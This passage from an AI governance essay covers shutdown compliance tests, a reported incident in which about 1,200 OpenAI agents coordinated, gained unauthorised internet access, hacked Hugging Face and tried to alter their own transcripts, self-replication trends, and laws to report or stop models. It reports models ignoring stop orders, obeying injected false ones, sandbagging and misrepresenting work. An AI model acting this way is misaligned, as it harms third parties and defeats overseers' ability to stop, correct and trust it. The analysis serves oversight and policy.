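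Nayebi also proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever break the rules, which limits how well people can check copies that somebody else has altered. An agent might, for example, misbehave only if some other program eventually finishes running. A perfect checker would have to determine whether that program finishes, and no general method can do this for all programs. People can still check an agent over a limited number of steps, but a clean result covers only those steps and that version. Somebody would have to repeat the check after every alteration, with the cooperation of whoever holds the copy.

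### How current models respond to an order to stop

These theories describe agents that calculate expected values, and today's language models may not work that way. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models by inserting an order to stop at various points in recordings of agents working on programming tasks, then observing how each model continued. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first ask for a check of the order's digital signature, which showed whether the order came from the trusted operator.

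Across 63,000 tests, models failed to stop in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The table gives results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set with the most failures. The table's last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers hid a false stop order in a file or query result the agent was reading, so the agent was wrong to stop.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a false order |
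|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 3.8 27B** | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| **Kimi K3** | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| **Grok 4.6** | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check who sent an order, models tended either to obey false orders or to ignore genuine ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always obeyed genuine orders but also stopped for most of the false ones. Fable 5 rarely obeyed false orders but ignored almost a quarter of the genuine ones. The signature check greatly reduced failures for most models, which is a strong argument for giving agents one.

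Checking whether an order was genuine did not eliminate failures to follow it. In recordings of real developers' sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the check had confirmed the order. Models often explained that the task came first or was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was ordered to stop because its budget was running out, it treated the order as a reason to hurry and apply its fix.

These failures look more like persistence with a task than an attempt to survive. The tests measured how models answered a request to stop, and did not give them a chance to obstruct a forced stop. A developer can end a session on its own servers whatever the model replies, so the reply matters more where the overseer can only ask.

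A signature check also protects only the operator whose key it recognises. In these tests, the model's instructions specified that operator. Anyone holding a stolen copy can write instructions that specify themselves instead, so the copy might check the signature on every order correctly and still follow the thief's orders.

### What Anthropic asks of a stolen model

Developers can instead try to train a model to recognise whose authority is legitimate. In January 2026, Anthropic published Claude's constitution, which describes how its models should think and behave. Under the constitution, Claude should not undermine legitimate efforts to correct, retrain or shut it down. It may object openly, but it should not use deception or sabotage to get its way.

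Under the constitution, Claude should also be honest with its overseers, behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being watched, and not secretly withhold effort. A model that underperforms on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, would score low on tests and lead its developer to underestimate it. Honest reports from the model could help testers find an ability they had not thought to look for, but they cannot replace tests, because a model that is willing to hide an ability may also lie about it, and even a truthful model may not know everything it can do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that current systems sometimes misrepresent their work.

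The constitution has a separate rule for cases where Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or that people inside Anthropic are training it without authorisation. Claude should then stop helping and become passive, but it should still not deceive people, sabotage their work, try to escape, or resist retraining or shutdown. Anthropic does not want a model's belief that its overseers are illegitimate to justify dangerous behaviour, because that belief might be mistaken or somebody might have planted it.

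This is a sensible choice, but it makes the protection easy to remove. A thief who wants a useful model can retrain it, and a model that followed the rule perfectly would not resist. The rule is also only a learned disposition, and existing tamper-resistance methods have not stopped skilled attackers from training such dispositions away. A model also can't easily get strong evidence that it has been stolen, since it has little information beyond what its holder provides.

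A model that resisted retraining by a thief might keep its safeguards for longer. But it would have to correctly identify the thief, and the same resistance could stop its real developer from fixing a dangerous fault. Models often misjudged simple stop orders in Biyani and colleagues' tests, so passivity is the safer rule. Passivity may delay a careless thief, but protecting against a capable one requires preventing the theft.

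### Twelve hundred instances at once

Tests usually examine one agent at a time, but developers run thousands. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of what can happen when many instances act together.

OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents a set of cyber evaluations, which each was supposed to complete in isolation. According to Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026), two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI described as even more capable. Chan and colleagues write that the agents then coordinated on a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

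In its August investigation, METR found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, an average of almost 60 per agent. About 700 agents joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of "tens of thousands of automated actions". The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI worked that out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

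Early reports, including Fortune's, said the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test. METR studied their behaviour and reasoning and concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. If the agents were looking for whatever determined their score, better protection for the answers would not have removed the reason for the attack.

The attack shows that agents can weaken oversight while pursuing something else. Overseers need accurate transcripts to find out what went wrong, and these agents tried to change their own. Neither of their motives involves survival, so the attack is not evidence that agents resist shutdown in the way Soares and colleagues feared. Hudson warns of a related problem, in which a system prevents its own shutdown as an unintended side effect of other actions.

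A good test score also gives less assurance as the number of agents grows. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to stop in 0.3 percent of the Terminal-Bench tests that offered a signature check. If 1,200 agents each had that chance of failure, independently of one another, three or four would carry on, on average, and the chance that all of them stopped would be less than 3 percent.

Agents that run from the same weights are not independent, and these could also influence each other through messages. In the extreme case, all 1,200 would react identically, so 99.7 percent of orders would stop every agent and the rest would stop none. The average number of failures would be the same as if the agents were independent, but a failure of the whole group is much more dangerous and much harder to find by testing agents one by one. Developers need to test groups, watch the channels between agents, and have a way to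 halt every instance from outside without any agent's cooperation.

OpenAI was only trying to evaluate its models, but the attack had large consequences for the company, which later paused some training. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clem Delangue asked OpenAI for the details of the hack and for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. Still, the agents were running on OpenAI's systems, and the company could stop them once it knew what they were doing.

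### Can a system keep copies of itself running?

An agent that set up copies of itself elsewhere would be much harder to stop. The UK's AISI has tested some of the abilities this would require, and the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent between 2023 and 2025 (*Frontier AI Trends Report*).

The tests used simplified tasks in controlled settings, mostly from the early stages of replication. In a real attempt, a system would have to complete many such tasks in sequence without anyone noticing, which AISI considered unlikely for the models it tested. A model's success when instructed to replicate also doesn't show that it would try to do so unprompted.

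A 60 percent score on single steps can overstate the danger. If an attempt has five steps and each independently succeeds 60 percent of the time, the whole attempt succeeds about 8 percent of the time. This reassurance may not last, because a moderate improvement on each step can make overall success likely. At 90 percent per step, the whole attempt succeeds 59 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since real attempts may have more steps and systems may be able to retry some of them.

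AISI's figures are also about a year old. Since then, models have completed network attacks that earlier ones could not, and OpenAI's agents have sustained an unauthorised operation for days. Neither is a test of self-replication, but both involve long sequences of actions, at which AISI thought the earlier models would fail. Its judgement about the 2025 models is therefore not a good reason to feel reassured about those of late 2026.

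### Finding copies that nobody controls

Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems might keep running outside their operators' infrastructure and form persistent networks that people could not easily contain. Even then, each copy would need chips, electricity and some way to pay for them. Companies that rent out computing power are therefore in a good position to find these copies.

They could verify that an accountable person or business stands behind each account, ask questions when nobody does, close accounts found running an uncontrolled system, and warn each other. O'Brien and colleagues suggested checks for new customers who rent more than 1,000 chips, but a copy the size of GLM-5.3 needs only about ten. Checks for single copies would therefore have to cover many more ordinary customers, taking more of their time and intruding more on their privacy.

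Providers would not have to find every copy at once to reduce the total. Suppose each copy creates *b* new ones a month on average, and providers then find and shut down a share *d* of all copies. Each month, the total changes by a factor of

(1 + b) × (1 − d)

If each copy creates *b* new copies a month and providers then shut down a fraction *d* of all copies, the number of copies falls only when *d* is greater than *b* / (1 + *b*). For example, if each copy creates one new copy a month, providers have to shut down more than half of all copies each month. Starting from 100 copies, shutting down 60 percent a month would leave about 26 after six months, while shutting down 40 percent would leave about 300.

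The calculation assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. If some providers don't check, or some copies run on private machines, the copies that are easiest to find will disappear first, and providers will be able to find a smaller share of those that remain. A response that works for a few months might then stall, with a few copies left where nobody is looking. International coverage would matter more than very strict checks by a few large companies.

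Payment companies could freeze accounts that no accountable person controls, and deployers could cancel any credentials the copies were using. Both steps would also affect legitimate businesses that run agents with little supervision, so those businesses would need a quick way to identify themselves and appeal.

Providers also need to know what to look for. A developer that lost control of a copy could tell them which model it was and how much computing power it needed, but only after noticing the loss. The warning would help most while there were still few copies.

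## Legal powers to demand a report or order a stop

A developer that discovers an unexpected capability has commercial reasons to say little and carry on. A law can require it to report the discovery, and can let a court or an official stop the model. The laws in force in December 2026 mostly require reports and less often provide a power to stop a model. The reports they require tend to be about incidents, so a developer may have no duty to report a surprising test result until something goes wrong.

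| Instrument | Does an unexpected capability trigger a duty? | Who must hear, and how fast? | Who can order a stop? | Does it cover internal use? | Does it reach other people's copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and its Code of Practice** (enforceable since August 2026) | Yes, if it undermines the developer's case that the risks are acceptable | The EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days of a serious incident | The European Commission can request a withdrawal, backed by fines | Only partly | It can limit further supply in the EU, but not erase saved copies |
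| **California's SB 53** (in force since January 2026) | Not by itself | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of an incident | Nobody under this law | Yes, through regular risk summaries | No |
| **New York's RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Not by itself | A new state office, within 72 hours of an incident | Nobody under this law | Largely as in California | No |
| **White House accord** (voluntary) | The company decides | A committee of the company's board, with no deadline | Nobody outside the company | Yes, it includes training | No |
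| **Anthropic's draft bill** (a proposal) | If an evaluator finds an imminent risk of a listed kind | The Commerce Department, within 72 hours | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Yes | At most, copies held by people subject to US courts |

SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois law (SB 315), according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). In the original 2025 version of California's SB 813, the attorney general would instead approve private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. A developer could lose its certificate over an unexpected capability, but the certifier could not order anyone to stop.

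### What the European Commission can demand

The EU AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

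The Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs it sends the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why the risks are acceptable. If the company later has reason to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation, it must update the report. More training, new tools or extra computation can be reasons for an update. The company must also generally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

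This instrument comes closest of any in the table to treating an unexpected capability as an event in its own right. Its weakness is that the developer judges whether its own explanation still holds. The six-month interval is also long if abilities double every four months.

The Code has separate deadlines for serious incidents, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

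- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment

If a panel of independent scientists alerts the Commission to a model, the Commission can run its own evaluation without waiting for the developer. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

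The Act exempts models that developers use only for research before putting them on the market, which leaves a large gap in its coverage of models inside companies. The Code expects developers to assess a model during development if they intend to release it in the EU, but a company that keeps its strongest system for its own research could avoid most of these duties. Publishers of open-weight models can skip some of the Act's paperwork unless the model has systemic risk.

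### What American states require

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The deadline for reporting an incident is 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

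California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. A developer whose model weights are stolen has no duty to report the theft until it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if the deception occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to alter their own transcripts, which might meet the definition, but a company's lawyers could easily argue that it does not.

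OpenAI's security team had recorded the company's breach of the Australian Medicare portal by 12 August, and the company emailed the Australian government on 10 September. The table applies each deadline to those dates to show how much difference the deadlines could make.

| Deadline | Latest date for a report | Days before OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|
| **New York, 72 hours** | 15 August | 26 |
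| **EU Code, five days** | 17 August | 24 |
| **California, 15 days** | 27 August | 14 |

These savings are hypothetical. New York's law was not yet in force, and the breach apparently injured nobody, so it probably would not have met California's definition. None of the three rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia, the only government that could fix the vulnerability in the portal. A reporting law therefore needs to require companies to warn the victim as well as the regulator.

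Singer and colleagues defend California's approach as a way of collecting evidence before legislators commit to rules that may soon be obsolete. Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The researchers accept that California still has to strengthen its evaluators and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

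Laws that rely on company frameworks give the companies a lot of influence over what the law requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that legislation increasingly bases reporting duties on these frameworks, and examines what they commit each company to do. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A company can therefore keep its more ambitious promises in a document that the state does not enforce.

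### A one-page accord

Federal policy has relied on voluntary promises. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

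The one-page accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors receives the results and makes sure problems get fixed. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) includes preventing models from hacking other systems, as models had done over the summer.

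An unexpected capability could pass through all four layers without anyone outside the company except the auditor hearing of it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. A company could choose a lenient auditor, and its directors could release the model despite a damning report. According to the accord, it may later make sense to turn the four layers into law. A federal "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027.

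### Anthropic's draft bill

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal law in Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft builds on the company's June policy framework, which covers only makers of very large models whose annual AI revenue is over $500 million or whose annual AI research budget is over $1 billion. Developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department.

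The power to stop a model would work in stages:

1. An outside evaluator, registered with Commerce, reviews the developer and its models. If it finds an imminent risk of a listed kind, it tells Commerce within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
2. Commerce decides whether the risk justifies a stop. The danger must be foreseeable and imminent, must involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, and must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
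3. Commerce takes its case to the federal district court in Washington, D.C.
4. A judge may suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that no other federal department or officer could suspend a model. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, later said that existing national security powers and export controls would remain, so the government could presumably repeat the June order against Fable 5.

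People who work on AI safety were mostly hostile to the draft. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that Commerce would have to show why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, without any deference from the judge. The judge would also have to consider how a stop would harm the developer. Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* collects this and other criticism. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft fairly reasonable, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. The one defence he saw for the high bar was that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse an emergency power to shut down its models.

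That worry is reasonable, since a government could use the threat of switching off a company's main product to extract almost any concession. But a court can guard against abuse by reviewing a stop either before or after it takes effect. CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI* describes a Senate proposal from September under which the government could block a model and the company could then challenge the decision in court. The model would stay off while the judge decided, whereas under Anthropic's proposal it would keep running.

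Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, prefers to stop first and argue later, because some AI accidents may be irreversible. His case is especially strong for published weights, because a judge's order cannot retrieve a model once people have downloaded it. The resulting attack might be months away, so a court that asks whether the attack is imminent would refuse to order a stop just before release, when the order could still work. Asking whether the loss of control over the weights is imminent would make more sense.

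Cimino said the draft would have required developers to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The damage was far below $1 billion, so a court could hardly have stopped the models involved unless someone showed that a much worse attack was about to follow.

### Amodei's principles, six weeks later

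In his 30 November essay, Amodei proposes five principles for legislation. One is the waiting period before a new model helps build its successor. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) lists the others as independently audited risk assessments that cover internal training and use, mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties they license, employee-like access for evaluators, and a link between the pace of development and progress in safety.

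The last principle would make capability itself a reason to stop, even without proof that a disaster was close. An Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV quotes Amodei's call to block models that cross certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security."

| Issue | Draft bill reported in October | November principles |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason for a stop** | Imminent catastrophic risk | A capability threshold crossed without matching safeguards |
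| **Who checks the model** | Evaluators that register with Commerce but need no licence | Government agencies or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators |
| **Pace of development** | No limit | A waiting period and a link to safety progress |
| **State laws** | Overrides some rules on disclosure, evaluation and incidents | Federal law mainly sets a minimum, and states may go further |

Licensing auditors matters because developers would choose and pay them. Bullock expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest, least demanding checks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

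Between the two documents, Cimino said that Anthropic would rewrite the wording on state law so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate whether a developer is able to shut down a model. The company would also reconsider the damage thresholds and look for ways to stop developers from choosing evaluators who are likely to favor them. The November essay goes further on most of these points, but it is an outline. Tech Trenches observes that the essay gives no bill text, sponsor or committee for the speed limit, and trusts the document written for congressional staff more than the one written for the public. That caution is reasonable until Anthropic circulates a revised bill.

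In a letter to California's governor on 15 October, Anthropic opposed any requirement to build a "kill switch" for an entire model, preferring to disable a single agent or cut off a single customer. This position fits poorly with the summer's incidents. The targeted approach works well against one criminal but would have been far too slow against 700 agents attacking together. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 within hours also shows that a developer can stop a whole hosted model if it has to.

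OpenAI published a statement on the same day as Amodei's essay. In it, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to promise the same. Altman added on X that there must be limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The statement doesn't include a numerical threshold, a timetable or a body to enforce the promise. Pachocki's perplexity proposal could supply a numerical threshold but not an enforcement body.

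### Can a fixed threshold catch a surprise?

Legislators use three kinds of threshold, based on training computation, the size of the harm, or tested ability. Each kind can fail to detect an unexpected capability.

Training computation is easy to count but can be a poor guide to what a model does. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's line. Later techniques could improve the model while barely changing the legal count. With the fivefold gain that Davidson and colleagues found many of these techniques could bring, it would perform like a model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 operations, well over the EU's line. With a twentyfold gain, it would perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26, over California's line too.

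The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission place a model under the stricter rules based on its abilities, even if its training used fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations, but someone has to notice those abilities first.

Thresholds based on harm are broad enough to include an ability nobody predicted, but the draft bill narrows them by listing three sources of danger. If a model proved unexpectedly good at manipulating people on a huge scale, Commerce could not ask for a stop unless it could connect the danger to a weapon, a cyberattack or an escape. According to an essay in Lawfare, many bills treat AI as a static technology, so their definitions may not fit the next generation of models.

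Tested ability is the most direct measure, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds thresholds based on it in developers' own policies. But a test can only detect an ability that someone thought to test for.

A law could instead require developers to file forecasts before training, with a range for each test, and to report any score above the range. If the tests were broad enough, the regulator would learn of abilities that no legislator had listed. With 40 tests and accurate 95 percent ranges, an average of one score per model would exceed its range by chance and cause a false alarm. That rate is acceptable if an alarm only requires a short confidential report, but far too high if it triggers an automatic stop.

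Developers might respond by forecasting very high scores, so that no result would exceed the forecast. The law could discourage this by requiring safeguards to match the forecast. A company that predicted a dangerous ability would have to prepare for it, which is what the overseers want.

### Do such rules protect the largest companies?

The critic at Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests, an embedded evaluator and a long wait, while a laboratory trying to reach the frontier must bear the same costs with a fraction of the money. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 4 percent of it on compliance, and one with $50 billion would spend 0.04 percent.

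Exempting small developers spares them most of the burden, but requirements then rise sharply at the threshold. Anthropic's framework would also cover a start-up with no revenue if it spent more than $1 billion on research. This is sensible for safety, because a model's danger doesn't depend on whether its developer has customers.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a proposed federal framework, suggests that because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. If taxpayers funded the tests, new developers would also avoid much of the cost. But the institute warns about the government's capacity to run them. Under the framework, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests overran a deadline,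 so an understaffed agency would let models through without anyone deciding that they were safe.

Liability is another check on favouritism. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they have followed every rule. A large company could not then rely on its compliance department to protect it from liability.

### Should federal law replace state law?

Technology companies want a single national rulebook. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that states considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. The trade group estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also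 covers AI laws in general, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of a few safety rules for frontier developers.

Congress has moved away from the industry's position. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let states keep laws that are more protective, but she had not yet published the full text. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects legislation to have a better chance when Democrats take control of both chambers in January, but says the White House may resist.

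Duplicate reports are a nuisance, but a common form sent to every state at once would be a simple fix. Removing the states' power to stop a model is a much bigger step. Calvin objected that Anthropic's draft would prevent state courts from suspending a dangerous model while making it very difficult for the federal government to stop one. State courts may soon have to decide such a case, because eight states suing OpenAI have asked for an order barring further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards.

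A developer ordered to withdraw a model in one state may find it simpler to withdraw it everywhere, so one judge's mistake could deprive the whole country of a useful system. Fast federal appeals would limit the harm. A second authority able to act is still valuable when the first is understaffed or has signed a voluntary accord with the companies it would have to restrain.

### Weights beyond the border

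Laws act on people and companies. The EU's rules apply to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based, so the Commission could ask a Chinese company to withdraw an open-weight model from the European market. Hosting sites would probably comply, and European businesses would have a strong reason to stop using the model. The request would not affect a copy on a private server in a country that did not cooperate.

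Governments can more easily restrict the hardware a copy runs on than the copy itself. They could require cloud companies in their territory to refuse to run a named model, which would work best for models too large for most people to run at home. Amodei wants the United States to act earlier, by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres, and protecting weights and research secrets. These measures could delay the next foreign model and make theft harder, but they would not recover weights that have already been copied elsewhere.

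Another government may be willing to act if someone tells it what to look for. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Suppose agents from an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's network. US officials could use the hotline to explain that the attack was an accident, identify the model, and share the addresses it was using. China could cut the connections and would have less reason to treat the intrusion as an act of war. If copies were running on Chinese servers, US officials could ask for help in finding them.

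The hotline could not compel either side to answer, and it would be useless until someone knew whose system was responsible. After the Hugging Face attack ended, OpenAI took a week to work out that the agents were its own. Each government might also hesitate to reveal that a domestic company had built something so capable. A warning need not explain how the model works, so the two governments could agree in advance on a short list of facts to exchange, starting with which systems are under attack and how to block the attacker.
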